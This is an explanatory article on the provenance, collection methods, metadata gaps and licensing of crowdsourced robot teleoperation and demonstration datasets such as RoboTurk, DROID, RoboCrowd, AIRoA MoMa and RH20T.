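# Provenance and auditing of crowdsourced teleoperation and demonstration datasets for robots

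## What robot demonstration datasets contain and why their origin matters

A robot demonstration dataset is a collection of recordings of people carrying out physical tasks. Most recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot directly, from beside it or from another country, while a computer stores the sensor readings and the commands. Engineers use these recordings to train a policy, a model that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. In a crowdsourced dataset, many of the people recorded are strangers to the engineers, and may be volunteers, paid operators or members of other laboratories.

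Robotics depends on such contributions because there is no public stock of robot data comparable to the internet text that language models learned from, as Potter notes in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). Every hour of teleoperation takes an hour of a robot's time and a person's. *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (Mandlekar, Booher and colleagues, 2019) reports an early attempt at Stanford to spread that work, in which 54 people steered three robot arms over the internet, using smartphones as controllers, and produced 111 hours of recordings in a week. A pool, meaning a dataset assembled from many contributors or many earlier datasets, can now hold more than a million recordings, of which the engineers who train on it could watch only a small part.

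### Inside one episode

Datasets divide this material into episodes. An episode is one recorded attempt at a task, and the sequence of robot states and actions inside it is its trajectory. Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024), in *DROID*, presented a dataset that 50 people recorded at 13 institutions with one model of robot arm. It makes a good specimen, because DROID's *Exploring the Dataset* lists every field. NVIDIA's dataset card *DROID* (2026), the public description of a converted copy, gives the rate as 15 time steps per second. A single step looks roughly like this (the values are invented):

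| Field | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images | Three colour pictures, two from beside the robot and one from its wrist | A red cup on a table, from three angles |
| Joint positions | 7 numbers | 0.12, −0.55, 0.03, −2.10, 0.01, 1.60, 0.78 |
| Gripper position | 1 number | 0.0 (open) |
| Action | 7 numbers | 0.10, −0.02, −0.15, 0.00, 0.00, 0.05, 0.0 |
| Instruction | Up to three wordings | "Put the red cup in the sink" |
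| Reward | 1 on the last step of a demonstration, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Timestamp (NVIDIA's copy) | Seconds | 4.0 |

State and action are easy to confuse. The joint positions are state data, which measure where the arm is. The action is the operator's command, which the arm may follow late, or not at all if it meets an obstacle. DROID's page describes the seven action numbers as six joint velocities and a gripper position, but the arm has seven joints, so the meaning of those numbers is not entirely clear.

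Producing a row like this takes processing, because cameras and joint sensors run at different speeds (about 30 and 100 readings per second in RoboTurk) and somebody has to decide which readings belong together. Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues (2026) describe in *AIRoA MoMa* how they aligned the recordings of 56 mobile robots at ten steps per second. When a sensor has delivered nothing new, their software repeats the last value and marks it as repeated. Without that marker, a stalled camera would look much like a motionless scene.

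Unlike everything else in the row, the instruction does not come from a sensor, and it may not match what was recorded. Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0* gives a sample command for LeRobot, the company's open-source robotics library. The operator types "Grab the black cube" once, before recording starts, and the software attaches the sentence to all five episodes that follow. The label records what the operator intended to do, so it stays the same even if the operator picks up the blue cube in the fourth episode.

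Success labels come in several forms. DROID's training version uses the reward on the last step, NVIDIA sorts its copy into a folder of successes and a folder of failures, and Takanami and colleagues label each step of a longer task separately. Without labels, a robot trained to imitate the demonstrations would learn from the failures as if they were examples to copy. Labeled failures can still be useful. Haddadin, Laptev and colleagues (2026), in *The Robot Data Factory*, count a failed attempt as high-quality data if the recording is good and the cause of the failure is known, and the robot maker AGIBOT kept and annotated episodes of recovery from errors in its 2026 release.

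### How a policy learns from recorded actions

Imitation learning is the training of a policy on examples of behaviour. Its plainest form, behavioural cloning, treats the task as curve fitting. The policy receives the observation $o_t$ at time step $t$ (images and robot state) together with the instruction $\ell_t$, and predicts an action. Training compares the prediction with the recorded action $a_t$ and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to shrink the average squared difference over all $N$ recorded steps:

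$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left\lVert \pi_\theta(o_t,\ell_t)-a_t\right\rVert^2$$

This formula treats the recorded action $a_t$ as correct by definition, whether or not it was a good choice. Suppose that in nearly identical situations nine operators move the gripper one centimetre to the right, around a glass, and a tenth moves it one centimetre to the left, into the glass. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the mean, 0.8 centimetres to the right, which none of the ten operators did. More bad episodes would move the mean further towards the glass.

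A wrong instruction is an error in the policy's input. For example, an operator might neatly place a cup on the shelf in an episode labelled "put the cup in the sink". Training on this episode teaches the policy to go to the shelf when the instruction mentions the sink. This is an instruction-trajectory mismatch, and inspecting the motion alone will not reveal it because the motion itself is sound. Correct episodes can outweigh the error if they cover the same situation, but there are none to do this when a rare instruction's only example is wrong.

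An episode's origin matters because some faults cannot be detected from the trajectory alone. A stalled camera leaves traces in the recorded data, but finding other faults requires knowing who made the recording, what the operator was supposed to do, or which program later rewrote the labels.

### From a shared pool to one's own robot

Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *SmolVLA* (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025) describes a small VLA with two parts. A vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, processes the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state. An "action expert" then turns the result into a chunk, a short run of consecutive actions.

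The action expert is trained with a variant of the loss above. Training mixes the recorded chunk $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $\tau$, gives the network the input $A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$, and penalises the squared difference between the network's output and $\epsilon-A$. At run time the model starts from noise and gradually turns it into an action. Training still treats the recording as correct. But when operators disagree, a model of this kind can keep their distinct behaviours apart instead of averaging them, so with a perfect fit it would steer into the glass about one time in ten.

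Training usually happens in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from a large pool of data, often covering many tasks and robots that its eventual user will never need. In fine-tuning, the user continues the training on a much smaller set of demonstrations from their own robot. Takanami and colleagues added a round between the two. They further trained a public model from the company Physical Intelligence on 15,952 hours of data from their own fleet, then fine-tuned it on five tasks, where it succeeded in 60 of 70 trials. Fine-tuning the public model directly gave 35 successes in 42 trials, nearly the same rate, but used four times as many training updates. The team does not treat the two runs as a controlled comparison.

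DROID provides better evidence that shared data helps. Khazatsky and colleagues added the DROID data when training policies for six tasks and measured a success rate 22 percentage points above the next best method, and 17 points above it in unfamiliar conditions. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that data from several kinds of robot had tripled the performance of its model RT-2 on real-world skills. Gains of this size explain why laboratories use recordings they did not make. As a result, a user who has checked all their own demonstrations still depends on pre-training data that somebody else chose.

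Researchers often compare policies cheaply on LIBERO, a benchmark that Bo Liu and colleagues published in 2023. It has 130 household-style tasks for a simulated robot arm, each with an instruction and a set of demonstrations. Three of its suites, of ten tasks each, vary one thing at a time: the layout of the objects, the objects themselves, or the goal. Another ten tasks each combine several steps. Liu and colleagues wanted to study how well a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next as it learns them in sequence. VLA researchers mostly fine-tune a model on the supplied demonstrations and count its successes on the same tasks from a range of starting positions. A high score therefore shows that a policy has learned those tasks in that simulator. Haddadin and colleagues caution that simulation cannot fully capture contact, sensing and hardware imperfections.

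Copies of LIBERO have provenance problems of their own. *LIBERO-90 v3 EEF (LeRobot v3.0)*, from the Hugging Face user GT-111, has 40 tasks, although the LIBERO-90 suite has 90. The title is probably wrong, since LIBERO's four ten-task suites would add up to 40.

### The main pools

Only some of the best-known datasets are strictly crowdsourced. RoboTurk relied on remote users. Individuals and laboratories uploaded the LeRobot community datasets, and Shukor and colleagues selected 481 of these to train SmolVLA. *Open X-Embodiment* combines 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories and covers 22 embodiments, or particular robot bodies with their own joints, grippers and cameras. Other datasets come from purpose-built facilities. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes a 4,000-square-metre site with 100 robots, and the Beijing centre behind RoboMIND runs more than 150, according to Zhang's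 *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* (2026). NVIDIA's *BridgeData2 LeRobot v3* (2026) repeats the original project's count for BridgeData V2, a collection of tabletop and toy-kitchen tasks.

| Pool | Released | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTurk (real robots) | 2019 | 2,144 demonstrations, 111 hours | Mandlekar and colleagues |
| BridgeData V2 | 2023 | 60,096 trajectories | NVIDIA |
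| Open X-Embodiment | 2023 | Over 1 million trajectories | *Open X-Embodiment* |
| DROID | 2024 | 76,000 trajectories, 350 hours | Khazatsky and colleagues |
| AgiBot World | 2025 | Over 1 million trajectories; 2,976 hours released | *AgiBot World Colosseo*; hours from Takanami and colleagues |
| LeRobot community datasets (SmolVLA selection) | 2025 | 22,900 episodes | Shukor and colleagues |
| RoboMIND | December 2025 | Over 300,000 two-armed trajectories | Zhang, from its maker |
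| AIRoA MoMa 5k | 2026 | 1,184,259 episodes, 5,025 hours | Takanami and colleagues |

Episode counts are a poor guide to a dataset's size because episodes vary widely in length. A RoboTurk demonstration lasts about three minutes, while an AIRoA MoMa episode, which covers a single step such as grasping a bottle, has a median length of 12 seconds. NVIDIA's copy of BridgeData V2 contains 50,415 episodes, over twenty times as many as RoboTurk, but its 1.8 million frames at five per second come to 100 hours. Published counts can also be inconsistent. RoboTurk's dataset page lists 2,114 demonstrations in its headline and 2,144 in the table below it.

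### Provenance, lineage, audit and curation

Provenance is the record of where an episode came from, what terms it came under, and what anyone has done to it since. In DROID's raw recordings, each episode has a metadata file that identifies, among other things, the building and the person who collected the data. The smaller version for training keeps only two file paths as episode metadata, so a user of that version who suspects one operator of careless work would have to trace the episodes back to the raw files.

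Lineage is the part of provenance that links episodes, dataset versions and trained policies to one another. NVIDIA states that it converted its copy of DROID directly from the raw data, but the copy has 57,639 successful and 14,268 failed episodes, against about 76,000 and 16,000 in the original paper. NVIDIA notes the difference but does not explain it. According to an undated notice on DROID's page, the team had missed 20% of the episodes when it blurred faces and copied the raw recordings to public storage, and was uploading the rest. This may explain part of the gap, but it is unclear whether NVIDIA worked from the incomplete set. The fields on NVIDIA's dataset card include no identifier for matching an episode to its original.

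An audit checks an existing dataset against stated criteria and reports the result, without changing the data. NVIDIA's card for a copy of BridgeData V2 includes a very small audit, which reports that the copy has 9,681 fewer episodes than the source project and that the robot type field is empty.

Curation changes what a policy learns from by selecting, removing, reweighting or relabelling episodes before training. Takanami and colleagues started with 80,809 recorded hours. They narrowed these to 75 tasks with about 38,000 hours, then discarded episodes with delayed timestamps, sudden jumps in joint position, implausible durations or corrupted video, which left 15,952 hours for training. For the public release of 5,025 hours, which also includes some later recordings, they applied stricter limits and removed every failure. These numbers fit Potter's impression that only a fraction of teleoperation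 data proves useful. Because the filters accepted or rejected each step on its own, 62.4% of task executions in the training collection still contain all their steps, but only 2.6% do in the public release.

The team also published the policy it trained on the 15,952 hours, but kept that collection internal. Outsiders therefore know the name and size of the policy's training collection but cannot audit its episodes.

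## How demonstrations are collected and what is recorded about them

How a demonstration is collected affects both the motion in it and the information recorded with it. An employee who operates a fleet robot repeats an assigned task on a numbered machine, while a student who stops at a robot near a café may abandon the task halfway and start to play. People who later train on the recordings can account for such differences only if the collector noted who was operating, where, and on which robot, and many collectors note only some of these details.

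### Remote crowds

RoboTurk's phone control dates from an earlier version that ran entirely in simulation. In *RoboTurk*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues (2018) wanted a controller that ordinary online workers would already own. The operator watches a simulated arm in a web browser and controls it by moving an iPhone. The phone tracks its own position with its camera and motion sensors, and a server converts that position into joint velocities for the arm. In a test with eight students, sorting objects into bins took an average of 90 seconds with the phone, 79 with a virtual-reality controller, 113 with a 3D mouse and 151 with a keyboard. The phone and virtual-reality times did not differ significantly.

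Contractors working remotely then recorded 137.5 hours in 22 hours of running time, so on average about six of them must have been online at once. The team thanked the Chinese data company DataTang for making the collection possible, which suggests that DataTang supplied at least some of the contractors. RoboTurk's *Robotic Skill Learning with Large Human Datasets* reports 3,224 demonstrations, 2,218 of them successful. The download RoboTurk describes contains only the successful ones, so it can't be used to study how remote workers fail.

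The 2019 system used physical arms, and the number of robots limited data collection because the laboratory had only three. Mandlekar and colleagues put users in a queue and gave each arm to one person at a time. Software filtered out fast hand movements, and the phone app checked that users were holding the phone correctly and moving slowly. All 54 participants began with a supervised hour, including a five-minute tutorial, and could then continue without supervision. The paper does not mention payment.

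RoboTurk has two conflicting totals, 2,114 and 2,144 demonstrations, and 2,114 is probably a typing error. The paper, the download page and the project overview all give 2,144. That number also fits better with the average length of 186 seconds and the total of 111.25 hours that Mandlekar and colleagues report. At that average length, 2,144 demonstrations come to 110.8 hours and 2,114 to 109.2.

RoboTurk sorts the videos of the real arms into folders by day, user, task and time, so researchers can extract everything one person recorded or hold it out for testing. The folder names do not identify which of the three arms was used. The fields listed for the simulated data include the date, time, software version and simulated environment but not the operator, which was apparently dropped from that release.

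*AXIS* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects demonstrations through a simulator that runs in the contributor's browser, without a phone. A keyboard, mouse, on-screen joystick or gamepad moves the gripper of a simulated arm. For each task, a small program called a success checker tests whether the objects have ended up where they should. Once they have, the browser packages and uploads the attempt. The dataset has 50,129 episodes across 207 tasks, and at its peak the system took in about 15,000 verified attempts in a day.

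There is some evidence that recordings made this way are useful. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that AIRoA also used, on the AXIS data before fine-tuning it. Its success rate rose from 83.9% to 88.8% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting, layouts and wording. The team had first replayed the demonstrations in a second simulator with varied lighting, textures and object positions, so the gain comes from both the crowd's demonstrations and this processing.

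Each AXIS episode includes the task, robot model, simulator version and timestamps, plus a contributor identifier "when available". Without the identifier, nobody can find the other episodes of a contributor who turns out to be careless or dishonest. A server reruns the success checker after upload, so changing the label in the browser would not be enough to pass off a failure as a success.

Zhao and colleagues do not list the input device among their fields, although it probably matters. The keyboard users in the 2018 test were by far the slowest, and Mandlekar and colleagues warned that keys tend to produce movement along one axis at a time. A policy trained on both keyboard and gamepad episodes would learn from two styles of motion that the metadata does not distinguish.

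### Volunteers

In *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) placed a two-armed robot near a university café for two weeks and let passers-by operate it. Users moved two small "leader" arms, and the robot's arms copied them from behind a plexiglass screen. Newcomers tapped their university ID card on a reader, completed a consent form, and took a tutorial of less than a minute. They then picked a task on a tablet. The 231 people who took part contributed 817 episodes.

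Nobody received money. The experiment offered sweets, interesting tasks and a leaderboard instead, and the team tried to measure what each of these did.

Users could keep the sweets the robot delivered, which served as the reward for some of the tasks. On the first day they could pick either a Hi-Chew or a Tootsie Roll out of a bin, and the two tasks were nearly equal in difficulty. Users spent twice as much time on the Hi-Chew task, and 81% of 16 people in a separate survey preferred the Hi-Chew. So the choice of sweet seems to influence how much data each task receives.

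To test users' interest, Mirchandani and colleagues offered the same sweet in an open bin and in a closed Ziploc bag. Users spent about four times as long on the bag, and the team concluded that people are drawn to a challenge. That may well be true, but opening a bag also takes longer than reaching into a bin, which probably explains part of the difference.

The leaderboard result is also hard to interpret. People who looked at the leaderboard gave more demonstrations, of higher average quality, than people who did not. But users chose whether to look, and keener users may have been more likely to do so.

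Users spent 54.2% of their time on the set tasks, 9.6% on the tutorial and 36.1% on free play. In one episode, a user picks up a Tootsie Roll after about three attempts, tries to make the robot unwrap it, and then delivers it. The researchers reviewed all the recordings by hand and gave each moment a task and a quality score from 0 (play) to 3 (smooth, with few retries). The first half of the Tootsie Roll episode received a 2 and the rest a 0, so a single label for the whole episode would have been wrong for half of it.

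Users also marked their own attempts as successes or failures, and each success earned 10 or 20 points on the leaderboard, which gave them a reason to over-report success. Users who rated their own performance low tended to produce worse data, but those who rated it high produced data ranging from poor to excellent.

The café data helped or harmed a policy depending on how the team used it. The team also collected expert demonstrations of the same six tasks and tested each policy 40 times per task. Training on the café and expert data together in a single round lowered performance on four of the six tasks. Training on the mixture first and then on expert data alone raised performance on four of the six, in one case from 20% to 40%. Some of the policies also grabbed several sweets at a time, as café users had done.

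Hobbyists who upload LeRobot recordings are volunteers too, but no research team arranges the scene for them or grades the results. They choose their own tasks and cameras and word their own task descriptions. The community datasets used to train SmolVLA average about 48 episodes each. The Hugging Face account that published a dataset may be the only clue to who recorded it, and that account can belong to one person, a laboratory or somebody who copied the data from elsewhere.

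### Managed fleets

In a managed fleet, one organisation runs the robots, trains the operators and assigns the tasks. The AI Robot Association (AIRoA) in Japan began on a small scale, with 18 trained operators in a laboratory fitted out like a home. They controlled Toyota's Human Support Robot, a one-armed robot on wheels, by moving a replica of the arm whose joints match the robot's one to one, and used a game controller for the remaining movements. *AIRoA MoMa Dataset* (Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that they produced 25,469 episodes, about 94 hours. The team recorded the operator, robot and software versions for these episodes, and noted the cause of each failure, such as a bad grasp or a misalignment.

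For the collection released in 2026, AIRoA used 56 of these robots at eight sites. The operators now sit in separate centres and connect over a private network, so AIRoA can hire people who live far from the robots. An application assigns their tasks, and dashboards track their performance. Takanami and colleagues state that operators complete proficiency training before they start, but do not report what they earn.

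Each task follows a template that fixes its steps in advance. To restock a shelf, for example, the operator drives to the shelf, grasps a bottle, and so on, while the system records when each step begins and ends. The 18.6 million labelled steps cover 99.7% of the recorded time. Each step's record includes its wording, its position in the task, the site, the robot, whether the step succeeded, and an identifier shared by all steps of the same attempt. These labels are much more detailed than those in the LeRobot example, where one typed sentence covers five whole episodes. However, the wording comes from the template, so it describes what the operator was supposed to do.

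Takanami and colleagues also looked for faults that they could stop at the source, and describe four:

- Video frames went missing when the wireless network was unsteady. The robots now record to a drive attached to their own body.
- The gripper signal was noisy. The team now limits its range and reduces it to open or closed.
- Some instructions did not match the motion. Automated checks that compare different kinds of data now catch such mismatches, although the team does not report how many they find or miss.
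- Some joint sensors had a constant offset, which made the trained policies drift slowly. The team now applies a separate correction for each robot.

The last repair requires a record of which robot was used in each episode. Within a single episode, this kind of offset looks like ordinary motion. It shows up when someone compares many episodes from one robot with episodes from others.

The public release, AIRoA MoMa 5k, includes site and robot identifiers, but Takanami and colleagues do not list the operator among its fields. A user can therefore train on some robots and test on others, but cannot tell whether an unusual way of grasping comes from one operator or many. The site identifiers are of limited use because two of the five sites supply 91% of the episodes, and therefore most of the variety in buildings and local habits.

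The team released 5,025 of the 80,809 recorded hours, a reduction of 94%. More than half of the loss, about 42,800 hours, came from selecting 75 tasks, which excluded recordings of other tasks regardless of their quality. Of the hours that remained, about 22,000 (58%) did not make it into the training collection. Most of these presumably failed the quality checks, but the team does not break down the loss by type of fault.

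Stricter limits for the release accounted for nearly all of the final cut to 5,025 hours. Failed attempts accounted for little of it, since only 2,484 of the 4,046,550 episodes in the training collection (0.06%) were labeled as failures. AIRoA set the stricter limits because it wanted to publish the cleanest part first, so many of the hours left out were still good enough for its own training.

Even in the raw recordings, only 0.8% of sessions were labeled as failures, compared with 6.6% of episodes in the 2025 dataset. The rates are not directly comparable, because one counts sessions and the other counts episodes, and the earlier team deliberately kept failures for research on error recovery. Still, 0.8% is low for work this difficult, and it would be useful to know how often an outside reviewer would agree with the labels.

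### Data vendors and recordings without a robot

Commercial collectors collect demonstrations both with and without robots. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026) presents more than 500 hours of a teleoperated Unitree G1 humanoid robot performing tasks in real homes in Southeast Asia, including restocking a fridge, sweeping the floor and hanging keys on a hook. Each episode has camera images, joint positions, actions, language labels and camera calibration (the cameras' position and optical properties), which is needed to work out distances from the images. The dataset's page does not describe the operators, their pay or the agreements with the households.

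Placing a robot in someone's home is expensive, so several collectors record demonstrations without one. One option is a handheld gripper with sensors, which a person uses directly on the objects. Takanami and colleagues point out that such devices record only the hand, so a developer who wants a robot to coordinate its wheels and arm still has to collect data on the robot itself. Another option is a head-mounted camera that films people working with their own hands. These recordings contain no robot commands, so a developer has to estimate the commands from the video or use the recordings for something other than direct imitation.

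BitRobot and FrodoBots (2026) released *RoboCap-IKEA-500*, a set of 494 recordings of people assembling IKEA furniture with cameras on their heads and wrists. They recorded all 16.3 hours in five days in July 2026. The equipment documentation is very detailed, with the sensor models, the rig, the time of the session and, for 412 episodes, the measured offsets between the cameras' clocks. It also notes that one device number has lost a leading zero.

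There is much less information about the work itself. The files do not identify the item of furniture, the steps or the outcome, and they include no camera calibration. The dataset card does not mention any record of who wore the cameras or what they agreed to. It also counts four head rigs but refers to five different rig identifiers.

The quality check on these recordings covers only timing. An episode passes if its streams are no more than six seconds apart, are missing no more than 1.5% of their samples, and have no gaps longer than six times the normal interval. All 412 checked episodes passed. A six-second offset is harmless if the user corrects it with the stored measurements, but at 30 frames per second, a user who ignores them could pair a hand movement with an image 180 frames away. The other 82 episodes have no measurements for making this correction.

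These free datasets also serve as samples of what their publishers sell. BitRobot invites readers of the HIW-500 page to ask about commercial rights or custom collection. Human Archive's *Ego500* contains 500 hours of first-person video of real work in more than 60 environments. It is free for non-commercial use, and commercial licences are available on request. When a vendor sells recordings on, the buyer depends on the vendor for every fact that is not in the files. If the vendor never stored an operator's identity, or removed it before the sale, the buyer cannot recover it by examining the video more closely.

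Pay is a large gap in this documentation. The RoboTurk paper on real robots and the AIRoA MoMa report omit it, and the vendors' pages don't describe pay or even the workforce. This matters to users of the data because payment terms influence what people record. Operators paid by the episode have a reason to hurry that hourly operators lack, and those paid only for successes have a reason to relabel failures as successes.

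The published accounts of RoboTurk, RoboCrowd, AIRoA MoMa and HIW-500 describe no deliberately faked recordings, but this is weak evidence that there were none. Timing checks like those for RoboCap-IKEA-500 would not detect a staged or repeated performance as long as the clocks agreed. RoboCrowd's researchers watched all 817 episodes, but doing so for several million would not be feasible.

### How much operators differ

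The 54 RoboTurk users differed widely in speed. Mandlekar and colleagues report that 60.8% felt comfortable with the system within 15 minutes and 96% within an hour. With practice, users learned to turn the gripper and approach objects from better angles, so they finished sooner without moving the phone more vigorously. A person's tenth recording may therefore look quite different from their first.

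The task could also change with the operator's experience. In the laundry task, where the robot flattens a piece of cloth on a table, beginners always received hand towels, while experienced users received jeans and T-shirts. Differences between early and late recordings may therefore reflect both the operator's skill and the difficulty of the task. Auditors can at least use the user and time in RoboTurk's folder names to tell how much experience an operator had.

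Differences in strategy caused more trouble than differences in speed. One user flattened a towel by picking up a side and then pushing the remaining flap open, while another lifted and dragged a corner. Mandlekar and colleagues could not train a working policy on all of the laundry data with behavioural cloning, which they blame on this diversity. They had some success after cutting the data down to segments in which the arm goes to a corner of the towel and lifts it. The individual demonstrations may have been good, and the failure may have come from averaging over operators who used different strategies.

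*Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study at Siemens in which three novices controlled a Unitree G1 through a headset that tracked their hands. One task was to make the robot pass an object from one hand to the other and drop it into a bin. After each attempt, some operators received written advice from an AI system about problems such as jerky motion, stalling or joints near their limits.

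| Operator | Advice on the handover task | Average time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 45 seconds | 67% |
| 2 | No | 72 seconds | 53% |
| 3 | Yes | 51 seconds | 87% |

Operators 1 and 2 worked under the same conditions, but one took 60% longer than the other, a large difference for two beginners on one task. The effect of the advice is much less certain. With only three people, operator 3 may have been better at the task to begin with, and Narayanan and colleagues call the study exploratory. An attempt counted as a success if it contained no more than three errors, and the system that gave the advice also identified the errors, so operator 3 may partly have learned to meet the system's criteria. The study did not test whether policies trained on the better-scoring episodes work better.

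RoboCrowd suggests an easier way to spot weak operators. People who performed the short tutorial smoothly tended to give better demonstrations afterwards, although the correlation was loose. A collector could use tutorial performance to decide whose recordings to review first. Tutorial performance would be a poor reason to reject anyone, given how quickly RoboTurk's users improved.

### Which facts each method keeps

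The table below compares the published descriptions. "Not listed" means that the description includes no such field or record, although the collector may hold the information privately. "Consent" means any record that the person operating the robot or wearing the camera agreed to the recording, so it does not include AIRoA's blurring of bystanders.

| Collection | Operator | Site | Robot | Calibration | Success | Consent |
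|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote crowd, real arms: RoboTurk | User folder | One laboratory; operators' locations not listed | Model known; individual arm not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Remote crowd, simulated arms: RoboTurk | Not listed | Does not apply | Simulated model stored | Does not apply | Only successes released | Not listed |
| Browser crowd: Zhao and colleagues | "When available" | Does not apply | Simulated model stored | Does not apply | Label from a program, which runs again after upload | Not listed |
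| Café volunteers: Mirchandani and colleagues | University ID card | One café | One robot | Not listed | User's own mark, plus quality scores by researchers | Form before first use |
| Hobbyist uploads to LeRobot | Uploader's account | Varies by uploader | Type field, sometimes empty | Varies by uploader | Varies by uploader | Varies by uploader |
| Managed fleet: Takanami and colleagues | Tracked in 2025; not listed for the 2026 release | Identifier | Identifier | Correction for each robot; values not listed | Label for each step; only successes released | Not listed |
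| Humanoid in homes: BitRobot | Not listed | Region known; individual home not listed | Model known; individual robot not listed | Cameras | Not listed | Not listed |
| Head and wrist cameras: *RoboCap-IKEA-500* | Not listed | Not listed | No robot; camera rig identified | Not included | Not listed | Not listed |

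## Licences, consent and legal duties

Anyone who trains on other people's robot demonstrations needs permission from both the owner of the recordings and the people recorded. The owner can license copying and reuse, but cannot waive the rights that the robot's operators and passers-by have over their faces, voices and homes. Creative Commons licences, which many robot datasets carry, explicitly exclude privacy and publicity rights, so a firm can comply with a dataset's licence and still break privacy law.

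### What the common licences permit

Copyright law reserves copying for the owner, so users of a dataset without a licence have no permission to copy it, even if anyone can download it. They have to rely on a legal exception, such as fair use in the United States.

Creative Commons builds its licences from a few standard terms. Attribution (BY) requires users to credit the source. According to Tianchi's *Dataset Licensing Guide*, CC BY lets users change and redistribute the material, even for profit, if they give that credit. Non-commercial (NC) rules out uses aimed mainly at commercial advantage or payment. Share-alike (SA) requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence. Some robot datasets instead use Apache 2.0 or MIT, software licences that allow commercial use if users keep the copyright and licence notices.

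These terms accumulate when somebody merges datasets. A pool of 60 CC BY datasets needs 60 credits. A single non-commercial dataset makes the pool unsuitable for a commercial product, though a firm can still use the rest if it can identify and exclude that dataset's episodes. Share-alike terms cause the hardest conflicts because they fix the licence of any adaptation. CC BY-SA requires adaptations to allow commercial use and CC BY-NC-SA requires them to prohibit it, so nobody can publish one adaptation of both without extra permission from an owner.

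However, pooling datasets does not always create an adaptation. Under version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, changing only the file format never does. If an engineer converts two datasets to the LeRobot format and stores them side by side, each keeps its own licence. But rewriting the instructions or adding new labels may well create an adaptation.

European law protects databases as well as the works inside them. If a publisher has this database right in a new database that includes a substantial part of a CC BY-SA 4.0 dataset, the licence treats the new database as an adaptation, but not the individual recordings in it. A publisher in Paris may therefore have a share-alike duty that a publisher in Boston does not have.

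### The licences of the main pools

Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *PhysicsLENS*, took single frames from 11 robot datasets to test video generators. They listed the licence that each source stated and kept it on every file they released. The table below combines part of their list with terms published by dataset owners and people who redistribute copies. DeepMind (2023) set the terms for Open X-Embodiment. *RH20T* (Fang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents over 110,000 robot recordings from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with video, force and sound. *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* is a pool of hobbyist uploads that builds on the collections behind SmolVLA.

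| Dataset | Stated terms | Commercial use under those terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | CC BY 4.0; Apache 2.0 for the software | Yes, with credit; users should also cite each contributed dataset | DeepMind |
| DROID | CC BY 4.0 | Yes, with credit | Khazatsky and colleagues |
| DROID, NVIDIA's copy | OpenMDW 1.1 | Yes | NVIDIA |
| RH20T, scenes 1 to 5 | CC BY-SA 4.0 | Yes, with credit and share-alike | Fang and colleagues |
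| RH20T, scenes 6 to 10 | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No, and the ban extends to trained models | Fang and colleagues |
| AgiBot World Alpha | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | No | Milkey and colleagues |
| LeRobot community pool, version 3 | Apache 2.0, with a warning about individual datasets | Yes, unless an individual dataset's terms differ | *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* |
| Humanoid Everyday | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Milkey and colleagues |
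| RoboCOIN (two-armed robots and humanoids) | Apache 2.0 with use terms | Depends on the use terms | Milkey and colleagues |
| GR00T-Teleop-GR1 (humanoid) | CC BY-NC 4.0 | No | Milkey and colleagues |
| Unitree G1 with Dex1 grippers | Apache 2.0; none for the UniBot-V1 challenge sets | Yes, except for the challenge sets | Milkey and colleagues |
| ALOHA and Mobile ALOHA (two-armed) | MIT or Apache 2.0, depending on the repository | Yes | Milkey and colleagues |
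| AIRoA MoMa 5k | Technical report gives none for the recordings; Apache 2.0 for the conversion software | Not clear from the report | Takanami and colleagues |

Some dataset owners write their own licence instead of using a standard one. Intel (2024) published a robotic welding dataset under a non-commercial research agreement that binds anyone who uses or distributes any part of the data. A firm's lawyers have to read each custom licence separately, whereas one reading of a standard licence covers every dataset that uses it.

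### A pool with two licences: RH20T

Fang and colleagues say RH20T has two licences because a company paid for part of the dataset. Each episode's licence depends on its scene number, which appears in the episode's folder name, for example `task_0001_user_0001_scene_0001_cfg_0001`.

Suppose a maker of warehouse robots has a pool that contains both parts of RH20T. It may train a commercial policy on scenes 1 to 5 if it credits the team. It has to remove scenes 6 to 10 before training. Deleting them afterwards would not help, because RH20T's terms forbid commercial use of any model trained on them.

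The firm's researchers could probably still use the full dataset for a published comparison of training methods, because the non-commercial term depends on the purpose of the use, not the user. That argument would be much weaker if the firm also used the experiment to choose the model for next year's product.

If the firm also wants to publish a corrected copy with rewritten instructions, it has to release its version of scenes 1 to 5 under CC BY-SA. It cannot use that licence for scenes 6 to 10, because that would allow commercial use. The simplest solution is to publish two datasets, or one dataset with a licence field for every episode.

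A firm takes more risk when it buys or downloads a trained policy than when it trains its own. If another laboratory trained the policy on all of RH20T, the ban on commercial use still applies, at least under Fang and colleagues' terms. The firm would only discover this if the laboratory had published a list of its training data.

### How terms get lost

The 791 datasets in the LeRobot community pool come from 235 contributors but carry a single Apache 2.0 label. The pool's maintainers warn that individual datasets "may have additional attribution requirements", but do not say which. They can only pass on the rights that contributors gave them, so if one contributor chose a non-commercial licence, a firm that relied on the pool's label to use that data commercially could still be infringing.

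The pool keeps each contributor's account name as a folder name, so a user can look up the original pages if they still exist. At two minutes per dataset, checking all 791 would take about 26 hours, which is tedious but manageable for a firm that wants to build a product on 251.5 hours of recordings.

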